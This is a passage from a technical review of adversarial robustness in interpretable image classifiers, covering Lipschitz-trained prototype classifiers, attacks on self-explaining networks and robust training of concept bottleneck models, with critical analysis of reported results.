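The GLVQ classifier has one prototype per class, and each prototype starts as a randomly chosen training image. Training adjusts the prototype's pixels, and the backbone converts the resulting image into features. Users can therefore view the prototype as an image, which they could not do if training moved it freely in feature space.

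To choose $L$, Khan and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 1. Above about 0.7, the penalty was almost always zero because ordinary training already kept the stretch on noisy copies below that value. Lowering $L$ below 0.032 had no further effect. Even at $L=0$, which penalizes any movement of the features, the backbone did not map all images to one point, because that would have made the cross-entropy large.

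The backbone can lower the loss by shrinking all its features while the linear layer enlarges its weights to compensate, which would leave the network just as easy to attack. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, partly counteracts this. Khan and colleagues recognize that a smaller $L$ also shrinks the margins, but they do not report the margins of their trained models, so we cannot tell what radii the theorem would give even if $L$ were exact.

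### Six models on three datasets

The experiment pairs each of two backbones, one trained with the Lipschitz penalty and one without, with three classifiers: the linear layer from the first stage, GLVQ, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits flat boundaries with a wide margin. For each backbone, the three classifiers use the same features, so any difference between them comes from the last step.

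Khan and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, whose 9,469 training photographs they reduced to 64×64 pixels. The backbones are small, with two convolutional layers and 16 output features for MNIST, and three layers and 64 features for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They trained each backbone for 50 epochs. The accuracies are averages over five-fold cross-validation within the training images, in which each fifth of the images serves once as the test set.

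| Classifier | Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | 98.24% | 78.97% | 73.20% |
| Linear | yes | 98.36% | 76.31% | 65.19% |
| SVM | no | 98.34% | 78.79% | 78.14% |
| SVM | yes | 98.46% | 76.82% | 68.35% |
| GLVQ | no | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |
| GLVQ | yes | 98.09% | 76.49% | 67.19% |

For the prototype classifier, the penalty changed clean accuracy by +0.27 points on MNIST, −2.69 on CIFAR-10 and −9.21 on Imagenette. At one point Khan and colleagues state that clean accuracy stays within one percentage point of the baseline, but their figures support this only for MNIST.

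Part of the accuracy loss on Imagenette may come from stopping too early, because the penalized backbone learned more slowly there. The choice of classifier mattered less. GLVQ was within two points of the best classifier on the same backbone in every case, so replacing a linear layer with prototypes had little effect on accuracy.

### Accuracy under attack

Khan and colleagues attacked the models with FGSM, PGD (40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets), and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the class.

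On MNIST, GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust model. Under PGD at a budget of 0.20, it kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three models without the penalty fell to nearly zero. Under FGSM, it kept about 81% at 0.20 and 43% at 0.40. The C&W attack needed an average perturbation of length 2.93 to change the model's prediction, compared with 1.57 for GLVQ without the penalty. For both the linear layer and the SVM, the penalty raised this length from 0.91 to 1.79.

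Other methods do much better on MNIST. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 93% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.3, and Voráček and Hein's prototypes with $\ell_\infty$ distance had a certified accuracy of 78.7% at that budget without a backbone. The test images and attacks differ between these experiments, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

The evidence on colour photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the penalty did best under FGSM and PGD, but it showed no gain under the C&W attack, where the average perturbation had a length of 0.194 both with and without the penalty. So on average, the penalty had not moved the decision boundary further from the images in the $\ell_2$ norm. These results do not strictly conflict, because FGSM and PGD limit the change to each pixel separately. But they leave open whether the penalty made the network more robust or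 made its gradients less useful to PGD.

On Imagenette, the C&W figure for GLVQ rose from 0.387 to 0.414. This increase is within one standard deviation and smaller than the variation between runs. Two runs of the same attack on the linear model without the penalty gave 0.36 and 0.46. Under PGD, the SVM with the penalty was the most robust model as long as accuracies remained substantial, and GLVQ was second. GLVQ led under FGSM for budgets above about 4/255, but its accuracy was only 10.8% at the largest budget, 17/255.

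It is also unclear how much the penalty helped the linear layer and the SVM on colour photographs, because Khan and colleagues first report clear gains for both at small budgets but later write that the improvement occurred only on MNIST.

### Why the prototypes did better than the linear layers

Even without the Lipschitz penalty, GLVQ was more robust than the linear layer and the SVM on the same backbone, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier mattered more than the penalty. They attribute GLVQ's advantage to its hypothesis margin, which they say a linear layer lacks. They could not explain why the SVM, which also maximizes a margin, benefited less from the penalty.

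The contrast with the linear layer is too strong. A linear layer also has a margin, since the distance from a feature vector to a flat boundary has a simple formula, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* uses this margin. With one prototype per class, GLVQ also has flat boundaries, which a linear layer could reproduce. The advantage must therefore come from where training placed the boundaries, or from the attacks.

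The attacks did differ. FGSM and PGD tried to raise the cross-entropy of the linear layer and the SVM, but for GLVQ they tried to raise the GLVQ loss, which depends on the squared distances $d^+$ and $d^-$ to the nearest right and wrong prototypes through $\mu=(d^+-d^-)/(d^++d^-)$. The derivatives of $\mu$ are

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial d^+}=\frac{2d^-}{(d^++d^-)^2},\qquad\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial d^-}=-\frac{2d^+}{(d^++d^-)^2}$$

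If $d^+=1$ and $d^-=9$, the gradient gives nine times as much weight to increasing $d^+$ as to reducing $d^-$. The attack then mostly pushes the image away from its own prototype, in whatever direction it already deviates, and only weakly towards the wrong prototype. A single FGSM step can waste much of its budget on this, while PGD can change direction as the two distances become more equal. This would fit Khan and colleagues' results, where the gains were striking under FGSM and more modest under PGD and C&W.

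An attack on the plain difference $d^+-d^-$ would test this explanation. The explanation probably does not account for the whole advantage, because on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the C&W attack also needed larger perturbations for GLVQ than for the linear layer without the penalty.

### Why the radius is not certified

The theorem requires a bound that holds for every image within the radius. Lipschitz training only penalizes violations on the noisy copies it draws, and some remain even on those copies. For several weights $\lambda$, Khan and colleagues measured how often the backbone exceeded 0.032 on these copies, and its average stretch. The accuracies below come from this sensitivity analysis and differ slightly from those above.

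| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Pairs over the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
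| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

At the chosen weight of 10, a quarter of the pairs exceeded the limit on MNIST and 95% did on CIFAR-10, where the average stretch was 2.5 times the target. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the violations, but on colour photographs it ruins the classifier long before the violations disappear. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their models' robustness as empirical, not certified.

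Even a violation rate of zero would not give a certificate, because random noise rarely points in the direction that the backbone stretches most. Suppose the MNIST backbone were a linear map from 784 pixels to 16 features. Such a map has at most 16 perpendicular directions that it does not flatten to zero, each with its own stretch factor. Averaged over random directions, the squared stretch is the sum of the 16 squared factors divided by 784. The largest squared factor is at least that sum divided by 16. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

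$$\sqrt{784/16}=7$$

times the root-mean-square stretch on random noise. With an average stretch of 0.028, it would be at least 0.196, six times the target. The radius in the earlier example would shrink from 1.875 to at most 0.31, or about 0.011 per pixel. The actual backbone is not linear, so this is only a rough guide to how far a sampled average can be from the worst case. The measurements also concern training images, while a certificate for a new photograph needs a bound around that photograph.

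Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, made the same objection to random pairs in work on image-generating networks. He argued that the violation on such pairs is far from its maximum, and proposed using the gradient to find a neighbour that the network stretches much more. Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP*, started from a set of image pairs and used gradient ascent to move both images in each pair so that the network stretched them more, then computed the penalty. Both methods make the check stricter but need extra backward passes. Neither gives a certificate, because a gradient search can miss the worst pair, just as an attack can miss an adversarial image.

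Bungert and colleagues also proved that as the penalty's weight grows, the optimal network's Lipschitz constant cannot rise and its training loss cannot fall. If the network's parameters converge as the weight goes to infinity, they converge to those of a network that gives the same output for every input. The accuracy of 30.7% on Imagenette at $\lambda=100$ reflects a move toward this constant output.

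### How to get a true bound

A developer can obtain a proven $L$ by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers, because the network's constant is at most their product. A linear or convolutional layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input, and a ReLU's is 1. Brau and colleagues describe designs that hold every layer's constant at 1 or below, so that the certificate takes a single forward pass. One such design computes the weights from free parameters with a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix.

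For an ordinary network, the product is a valid bound but usually far larger than the true constant, because the layers rarely all stretch the same perturbation. The MNIST backbone that Khan and colleagues used has only two convolutional layers and a final linear one, so they could have computed the product and reported a certified radius, though perhaps a tiny one. A backbone with a constant of 1 by design would give a stronger result, since GLVQ's margin in feature space would then also be a certified radius in pixel space. Training would still have to produce large margins, because a network with a proven constant can place its boundaries close to the images.

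The certificate divides by $L$, so underestimating $L$ inflates the certified radius. The power method, a common way to compute a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below and underestimates it if stopped early. Brau and colleagues report that researchers who examined one published certifier exploited flaws of this general kind. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certificates allowed. An average over random noise, like the one in the Lipschitz training experiments, can underestimate $L$ by much more.

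### Cost and the missing baseline

Khan and colleagues say the penalty adds one forward pass per batch. But the gradient of the penalty also flows back through the features of the noisy copies, so by the count used for adversarial training, each batch takes about two forward and backward pairs, about a quarter of the eight for PGD training with 7 steps. Khan and colleagues do not report training times. Slower learning on Imagenette offsets part of the saving in computation. After 50 epochs, the penalized backbone had a validation accuracy of 65.1%, compared with 74.7% for the ordinary one.

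FGSM training also takes two pairs per batch, so an FGSM-trained backbone would have been a natural comparison at equal compute. But Khan and colleagues did not train any model adversarially. They only quote published CIFAR-10 figures for TRADES, 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, and note that their own network is much smaller. Their experiments therefore show that the penalty can help compared with no defense, but not whether it balances accuracy, robustness and training time better than adversarial training does.

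They also did not use AutoAttack and ran each attack from a single random start, so the true robust accuracies may be lower than reported. They list both as limitations.

### An attack on the wrong loss

Khan and colleagues also report a mistake in their preliminary experiments with $L=1$. Their attack tried to raise the full training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty, instead of the classification loss alone. The penalty is not used for prediction, so the part of each attack step that went into raising it did not help the attack, and the models appeared much more robust than they were. Khan and colleagues corrected the attack and warn others about the error. Nakka and Salzmann's attack on the summed losses of two branches may have had a similar weakness.

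The April paper by Khalid and Paaßen also used $L=1$. It contains the same theorem and tests the linear layer and GLVQ, each with and without the penalty, against FGSM alone. GLVQ with the penalty was consistently the most robust, often by more than a standard deviation, and GLVQ without it came second. But according to the later paper, the penalty is almost inactive for $L$ above 0.7, so it should have made little difference at $L=1$. Neither paper states whether the published April results came from the experiments with the mistaken attack. Those results are weak evidence for the method until that is clear.

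The FGSM budgets in the April paper are also hard to interpret. They go up to 6.0 on MNIST, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace the whole image.

### What the prototypes explain

As with Adv-DPNP, each class has a single prototype, so an explanation attack has nothing to change. But the explanation is coarse, because it shows one picture of a typical class member and does not indicate which part of the input resembles it.

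A true Lipschitz bound would also protect explanations that use many prototypes per class. If $L$ is 0.032, a perturbation of length 1 moves the feature vector by at most 0.032, so its distance to any prototype changes by no more than that. Two prototypes would therefore keep their ranking if their distances differed by more than 0.064. The head-to-stomach attack on ProtoPNet would fail for the same reason if the bound held for each patch's features and the gap between the two distances was large enough. Khan and colleagues did not attack explanations or test part prototypes, and sampled training would not guarantee the bound.

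Even when prototypes are stored as images, the network's features for a prototype may not match what a user sees in it. The optimizer adjusts a prototype's pixels by following gradients through the backbone, as an attacker does to make an adversarial image. A prototype could therefore still look like the original training photograph while tiny pixel changes move it elsewhere in feature space. Lipschitz training reduces this risk by limiting how much the backbone amplifies small changes, which is a reason to use it even where it does not improve robust accuracy.

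Khan and colleagues judge interpretability by whether the model changes its prediction only when a person would. On MNIST, GLVQ with the penalty came close to this standard, failing mainly at budgets where the digits were hard to read. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a person would still name the right class at the largest budget tested, but the models had mostly failed by then. Neither paper reports testing the explanations on users, and Khalid and Paaßen call for such studies to find out how much interpretability remains with a deep backbone.

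## Adversarial training of the concept layer in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes the class from its concept scores, so its explanation is only as stable as those scores. The first attempt to train stable concept explanations penalized gradients, which stabilized the weights the network puts on its concepts but not the concepts themselves. Later work trained CBMs on images perturbed to change the models' concept scores.

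### The gradient penalty of self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a network (SENN) that computes each class score as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

One subnetwork computes $h_i(x)$, how strongly concept $i$ is present in the image. Another computes $\theta_i(x)$, the concept's relevance, which can differ from image to image. The explanation is the list of concepts with their relevances.

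Unlike a CBM, a SENN needs no concept labels. It learns $h$ as part of an autoencoder, so the concepts must retain enough information to reconstruct the image, and a sparsity penalty discourages overlap between them. Users interpret a concept by looking at the training images that activate it most. On MNIST, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

If the relevances could vary freely, the weighted sum would explain little, because $\theta$ could do all the work of an ordinary black-box network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore wanted $\theta$ to be nearly constant around each image. If it were exactly constant, the gradient of $f$ would be $\theta(x)^\top J_h(x)$, where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the pixels. Their regularizer penalizes any difference from this:

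$$L_\theta=\big\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\big\|=\Big\|\sum_i h_i(x)\,\nabla_x\theta_i(x)\Big\|$$

The second form follows from the product rule and shows that the penalty applies to changes in the relevances but not to changes in the concepts.

The penalty lowered a SENN's accuracy on MNIST only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the largest weight tried. On two tabular datasets, covering reoffending and breast cancer, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy as well.

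They measured stability by searching the neighbourhood of an image for the point $x'$ that maximizes

$$\frac{\|\theta(x)-\theta(x')\|}{\|h(x)-h(x')\|}$$

SENNs consistently scored better than post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. The ratio of the change in relevances to the change in concepts makes sense on tabular data, where the concepts are the input features, but it can mislead on images, where the network learns the concepts. A perturbation that changes both by 0.1 gives a ratio of 1. One that changes the relevances by 0.1 and the concepts by 10 gives a ratio of only 0.01, although it does far more damage to the explanation.

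### Attacking the concepts instead of the relevances

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and attacked it with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The attacker chooses a target image $x_t$ from another class and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|h(x+\delta)-h(x_t)\|+\lambda L_Y\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

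The left-hand term makes the concepts resemble those of the target, and the right-hand term keeps the predicted class at $y$. In one example, the concepts of a 9 became close to those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9. The regularizer kept the relevances nearly unchanged, as intended, but this did not protect the explanation.

Zheng and colleagues measured how close the perturbed digits in the test set came to the concepts of digits from other classes. These distances were typically smaller than the distance between an unperturbed digit and its nearest neighbour in its own class. If anything, the comparison understates the attack's strength, because the attack had only 100 random targets to choose from, while the neighbour search covered the whole test set.

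They also attacked PrototypeDL, an early prototype network that measures the distance between a whole image and each of 15 learned prototypes. A decoder shows the prototypes as pictures, and a linear layer converts the distances into class scores. In SENN's terms, the distances are the concepts and the layer's weights are the relevances. The weights are the same for every image, so PrototypeDL's stability ratio is zero, the best possible value.

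The attack still worked. Before the attack, one handwritten 2 was 0.23 from a prototype of a 2. Afterwards, its nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still labelled it a 2. Across the test set, perturbed digits were about as close to the prototypes of some wrong class as to those of the right one.

Zheng and colleagues suggested two remedies for the concept stage but tested neither. The first was to limit how fast $h$ can change with the pixels, similar to the limit Khan and colleagues later imposed on a backbone, and the second was adversarial training against explanation attacks.

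### Concept erasure, introduction and confounding

Sinha, Huai and colleagues tried adversarial training on CBMs in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. They first defined three attacks on explanations, all of which must keep the predicted class unchanged. A concept counts as present if its score is at least 0.5.

- *Erasure* lowers the score of one present concept until it counts as absent. The attacker repeats this separately for every present concept.
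- *Introduction* raises the scores of all absent concepts, to make as many as possible count as present.
- *Confounding* lowers the scores of the present concepts and raises those of the absent ones in a single perturbation.

The attacks follow the gradient of the concept scores, together with a term for the score of the predicted class, because the number of present concepts changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Each step changes every pixel by 0.0001. Erasure runs for up to 1,000 steps and the other two attacks for up to 5,000, but an attack stops early if the predicted class changes or the perturbation reaches the budget.

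Sinha and colleagues ran the attacks on the 112 concepts of CUB, the ten clinical concepts of the knee X-rays, and their own dataset, ConceptMNIST. The knee concepts have continuous values, so erasing one means shifting its value by more than 2, compared with the models' usual error of about 0.6. Introduction attacks do not apply to the X-rays, because every knee concept is present to some degree.

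ConceptMNIST gives each handwritten digit 12 concepts. Ten indicate which digit it is, and the other two indicate whether its printed form has straight lines and whether it has curved lines. After erasure, the concept "is a 4" can be marked absent even though the model still classifies the image as a 4. This can happen because a score of 0.4 for "is a 4" counts as absent but may still be higher than the scores of the other digits.

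### Robust Concept Learning

Their defense, Robust Concept Learning (RCL), applies the min-max scheme of adversarial training to the concepts. For a training image $x$ with concept labels $c$, an inner loop starts at $\tilde x=x$ and repeats the step

$$\tilde x\leftarrow\tilde x+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde x}L_C(g(\tilde x),c)\big)$$

where $g$ is the concept predictor and $L_C$ the concept loss. This raises the loss of all concepts together, so it resembles the confounding attack without the requirement to preserve the class. The optimizer then updates the weights to reduce

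$$\gamma L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda L_C\big(g(x),c\big)+\alpha L_C\big(g(\tilde x),c\big)$$

The three loss terms penalize errors in the class predicted from the clean image, the concepts predicted from the clean image, and the concepts predicted from the perturbed image. The class predictor $f$ learns only from clean images, so any protection for the class prediction must come from concept predictions that change less under perturbation.

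For the last term, the pseudocode in the appendix uses the class loss on $\tilde x$ instead of the concept loss. This would instead train the class prediction to survive a concept attack. It would also make little sense early in training, when $f$ has not yet learned anything, so the experiments more likely used the version in the main text.

The schedule, which Sinha and colleagues call hybrid training, combines the sequential and joint methods of Koh and colleagues. During the first half of the epochs, training updates only the concept predictor, with $f$ frozen and $\gamma$ set to 0. During the second half, it updates both parts together at a lower learning rate. The first half should make the concepts robust, and the second should recover some of the class accuracy that sequential training loses.

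With $K$ steps in the inner loop, RCL needs about $K+2$ forward and backward pairs per batch, the same as TRADES.

### How far the attacks still succeed

The table below shows the number of concepts removed by erasure and added by introduction, each as a percentage of the number originally present. The percentage for introduction can exceed 100%.

| Training | Erasure, ConceptMNIST | Erasure, CUB | Erasure, knees | Introduction, ConceptMNIST | Introduction, CUB |
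|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 114% | 33% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 71% | 30% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 102% | 31% |
| RCL, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% | 18% | 13% |
| RCL, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% | 13% | 23% |

In ordinary CBMs, the attacker could remove about half to two thirds of the concepts, one at a time, without changing the predicted class. An attack that used only the class score removed 4% or less of the concepts in the joint model, so the damage comes from targeting the concepts.

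RCL cut erasure by roughly two thirds on ConceptMNIST and CUB and almost eliminated it on the X-rays. RCL with joint training achieved most of this reduction too, so the improvement comes mostly from the perturbed images and not from the schedule.

The hybrid schedule does clearly worse in only one test, introduction on CUB, where its introduction rate is 23% compared with 13% for RCL with joint training. However, the appendix reports rates for the hybrid model of 7% at the same budget, 12% at twice the budget and 14% at two and a half times the budget. A larger budget should not weaken an attack, so the 23% is probably an error, and the two schedules may perform about equally on this test.

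For confounding attacks, Sinha and colleagues compared the lists of present concepts before and after the attack using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means no change. For the X-rays, they reported the average change in a concept's value.

| Training | Similarity, ConceptMNIST | Similarity, CUB | Average change, knees |
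|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Sequential | 0.44 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Hybrid | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| RCL, joint | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.0058 |
| RCL, hybrid | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.0019 |

On CUB, the hybrid RCL model kept 61% of its original concepts under confounding, compared with 31% for the joint model. This is a large improvement, but losing 39% of the concepts in an explanation could still badly mislead a user.

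### Why joint training gives more fragile concepts

When neither used adversarial images, sequential training resisted erasure better than joint training on all three datasets. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes the concepts more likely to correlate spuriously with the class, and that an attacker can exploit these correlations.

Leakage, the extra class information that joint training can encode in the concept scores, offers a more specific mechanism. The class loss depends only on how $f$ uses a score, not on whether the score is above or below 0.5. Some scores can therefore end up near this threshold, where a small change flips the concept but $f$ can still predict the same class from the other scores. In sequential training, $g$ is trained only on the concept loss, which pushes every score away from 0.5 and towards its label.

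Differences in concept accuracy cannot be the whole reason that erasure succeeds more often against joint training than sequential training. On ConceptMNIST, both had a concept error of 3%, but erasure succeeded 67% of the time against the joint model and 44% against the sequential one. Accuracy could still be part of the reason on CUB, where concept error was 13% for joint training and 7% for sequential training.

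The evidence is less consistent than the erasure results suggest. For introduction attacks on CUB, the difference between 33% and 30% is smaller than the variation between training runs. For confounding attacks on the X-rays, the order reverses, and the sequential model's concepts move almost twice as far as the joint model's.

The joint baseline for CUB may also be unusually fragile. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.001, a tenth of what Koh and colleagues used, so the concepts were less strongly supervised. Their concept error was 13%, about four times the 3.1% in the original work. A CBM with a stronger concept loss might have resisted the attacks better without any adversarial training.

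Sinha and colleagues did not combine sequential training with RCL, even though sequential training resisted erasure at least as well as hybrid training on every dataset when neither used adversarial images. A developer could train $g$ adversarially on the concept labels, freeze it, and then fit $f$. This would prevent the class loss from changing the concepts but would somewhat reduce class accuracy.

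### The price in accuracy

The appendix gives the errors on clean images. For CUB they are the percentages of wrong classes and wrong concepts, and for the X-rays they are root-mean-square errors.

| Training | CUB class | CUB concepts | Knee grade | Knee concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 19% | 13% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Sequential | 24% | 7% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 21% | 11% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
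| RCL, joint | 27% | 19% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| RCL, hybrid | 28% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.53 |

On ConceptMNIST, RCL raised the class error from 1% to 2% and left the concept error at 3%. On the X-rays, it made the grade predictions less accurate and the concept predictions slightly more accurate.

On CUB, the hybrid model's class error rose by seven points with robust training, from 21% to 28%, although Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of the ordinary and robust models as similar. ProtoPNet lost more, 20 points, with FGSM training in the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, but the budgets and networks differ.

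The rise in concept error matters more for the explanation. With 112 concepts per photograph, an error of 18% means about 20 wrong concepts on an unperturbed image, compared with about 12 for the hybrid model without RCL and 8 for the sequential one. The attack results do not reflect this loss because they compare the concepts predicted after the attack with those predicted before it, not with the true labels, so a wrong concept that does not change counts as robust. Whether RCL gives users better explanations on CUB therefore depends on how often they expect an attack.

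### Limits of the evidence

Sinha and colleagues started each test with 500 random images and dropped those that the model misclassified and those with a concept accuracy of 60% or less. (For the X-rays, they dropped images with large concept errors.) The robust models were therefore probably tested on easier bird images, as in the ProtoPNet experiment.

The stopping rule could also make a defense look stronger than it is. If an attack on the concepts soon changes the class, the attack ends, and the concepts may not have changed much. A model whose class is easy to change would then appear to have a stable explanation. Sinha and colleagues don't report how often this happened, which would settle the question, or the robust accuracy of the class.

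The knee results in particular look too good. The confounding attack moved the robust hybrid model's concepts by 0.0019 on average, 300 times less than it moved the joint model's, and the erasure attack's success rate stayed at 1% when the budget was doubled. RCL may have made the concepts extremely stable, but an attack that stopped early or got stuck would produce the same numbers.

The attacks are also similar to the training, since all three attacks and the inner loop of RCL take signed gradient steps that raise or lower concept scores. The attacks use the scores after the sigmoid, which flattens out for confident predictions, so a concept that the model confidently predicts to be absent contributes almost no gradient to the introduction attack. Attacks that use the values before the sigmoid, or that start from several random points, might reveal more weaknesses.

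The size of the perturbations is also unclear. The stated budgets are 30 for ConceptMNIST, 10 for the X-rays and 0.2 for CUB, but the attack algorithm clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. If the CUB budget is on that scale, it equals 51/255, which is easily visible, and the attack's 1,000 steps of 0.0001 could use only half of it. In that case, doubling the budget could not have helped the erasure attack, yet its success rate against the joint model rose from 65% to 99%. If the budget is on a scale from 0 to 255, ordinary CBMs lose most of their concepts to changes of less than one grey level. The comparison between models trained and tested in the same way may still hold, but the success rates cannot be compared with results at 8/255.

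The evaluation of RCL also lacks a baseline model trained adversarially on the class loss alone. Boopathy and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues found that such training stabilizes explanations as a side effect. Without this baseline, it is unknown how much of RCL's benefit depends on attacking the concepts during training.

### Later work on robust concepts

Few researchers seem to have studied adversarial training of the concept layer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) list only the RCL study under adversarial robustness in their table of vulnerability studies on supervised concept models. They credit two of ten CBM architectures with robustness to perturbations, but describe both as designs that respond better to user corrections, not as adversarially trained models. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) concentrates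 on whether the class prediction withstands perturbation.

The survey also covers backdoor attacks, which RCL does not address. Baniecki and Biecek knew of no backdoors in CBMs, but Sinha and Zhang describe one triggered by a set of concept values instead of a patch in the image. Training $g$ to resist pixel perturbations would not remove an association $f$ has learned between those values and a class.

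Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, used a different method to train the concept stage adversarially. Their model predicts attributes from the image, then infers the class with a probabilistic circuit, which models how attributes and classes occur together. On traffic signs with four attributes, such as colour and shape, they found that an attack on one attribute also made the network mispredict the others. They call this *attack propagation* and attribute it to correlations in the data. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in the dataset is white, so the network may predict the colour from the shape.

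The remedy is to pick one attribute at random at each training step, perturb the image to raise that attribute's loss, and train on both the clean and the perturbed image. The perturbation moves the colour features away from white while the shape label remains "diamond", which weakens the link between colour and shape. After this training, attacks on one attribute reduced accuracy on the others much less. RCL attacks all concepts at once, so it does less to train the network to separate them. Attack propagation may be worse on CUB, where the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, but Chen and Zhao did not test birds.

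Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks*, object to adversarial training itself because it prepares a model only for the kinds of perturbation used in training. Their method, AGAIN, leaves the perturbed scores as they are and repairs the explanation afterwards. It stores logical rules, such as "these two concepts always occur together" or "this concept never occurs with this class", each with a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. For a list of concepts $c$ and a predicted class $y$, let $\psi_i(c,y)$ be 1 if rule $i$ holds and 0 if not. The probability of the list is then

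$$P(c\mid y)=\frac{\exp\sum_i w_i\psi_i(c,y)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\sum_i w_i\psi_i(c',y)}$$

AGAIN accepts an explanation if this probability exceeds a fixed fraction $\tau$ of the highest value that any list could reach. The denominator cancels out, so if some list satisfies every rule, the total weight of the broken rules must be less than $\ln(1/\tau)$. With $\tau=0.5$, this limit is 0.69, so breaking one rule of weight 1 is enough for rejection. After a rejection, AGAIN switches concepts on or off to satisfy more of the rules and recomputes the class from the corrected list.

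Li and colleagues use the same three attacks as Sinha and colleagues and report that, under unknown perturbations, their method's explanations are more comprehensible than those of several other CBMs. The rules can detect an implausible combination, such as a dog with wings, but not an attack that replaces one plausible concept with another. The method also assumes that the attack has not changed the predicted class.

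CUB's concept labels describe the species, so the repair's rules linking concepts to species can restore the predicted species' standard concept list even if it doesn't match the bird in the photograph. If the attacker has also changed the predicted class, the repaired explanation will support the wrong species.

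## Whether a concept bottleneck makes the class prediction more robust

Robust Concept Learning protects the concepts that a CBM reports. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether computing the class from concepts makes the class prediction itself harder to attack than in an ordinary network.

### Filter or second target

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) might be more robust than an ordinary network because a perturbation can affect the class only by changing a concept score. An ordinary network can use any feature of a photograph to choose a class, including faint textures that an attacker can easily change. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* that CBMs withstood attacks better than standard convolutional networks, especially after sequential training. Adversarial training generally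 made both kinds of network more robust, but by different amounts.

A concept bottleneck may not make the class prediction more robust, because it gives the attacker a second target. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* showed that label-preserving attacks can easily change concept scores, and a class computed from unstable scores may be unstable too.

The structure of the network does not settle the matter. A post-hoc CBM, for example, takes the feature vector $\phi(x)$ of an already trained network, projects it onto one direction per concept, and computes the class scores with a linear layer. If $C$ holds the concept directions and $W$ the class weights, the class scores are

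$$W\big(C\,\phi(x)\big)=(WC)\,\phi(x)$$

An ordinary last layer with the weights $WC$ would compute the same scores. The bottleneck restricts which class boundaries the network can learn, but the learned boundaries may lie nearer to an image or further from it than they would without the bottleneck.

Research on information bottlenecks, a related idea, gives a reason to doubt reports that filtering makes networks robust. An information bottleneck uses a training penalty to limit how much an intermediate layer retains about the image, and it has no named concepts. Earlier studies had reported that such networks could be more robust than adversarially trained ones. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) attributed these results largely to weak attacks. On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.2 and enough random restarts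 reduced their networks' accuracy to zero.

They also built a toy problem with a wide feature and a narrow one. The wide feature ranges from -10 to 10, and its sign always gives the class. The narrow feature stays between -1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the class 90% of the time. A perfect filter would discard the narrow feature, but the trained network kept using it, so an attacker could lower the network's accuracy by shifting that feature by 1.

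### Perturbing generated images

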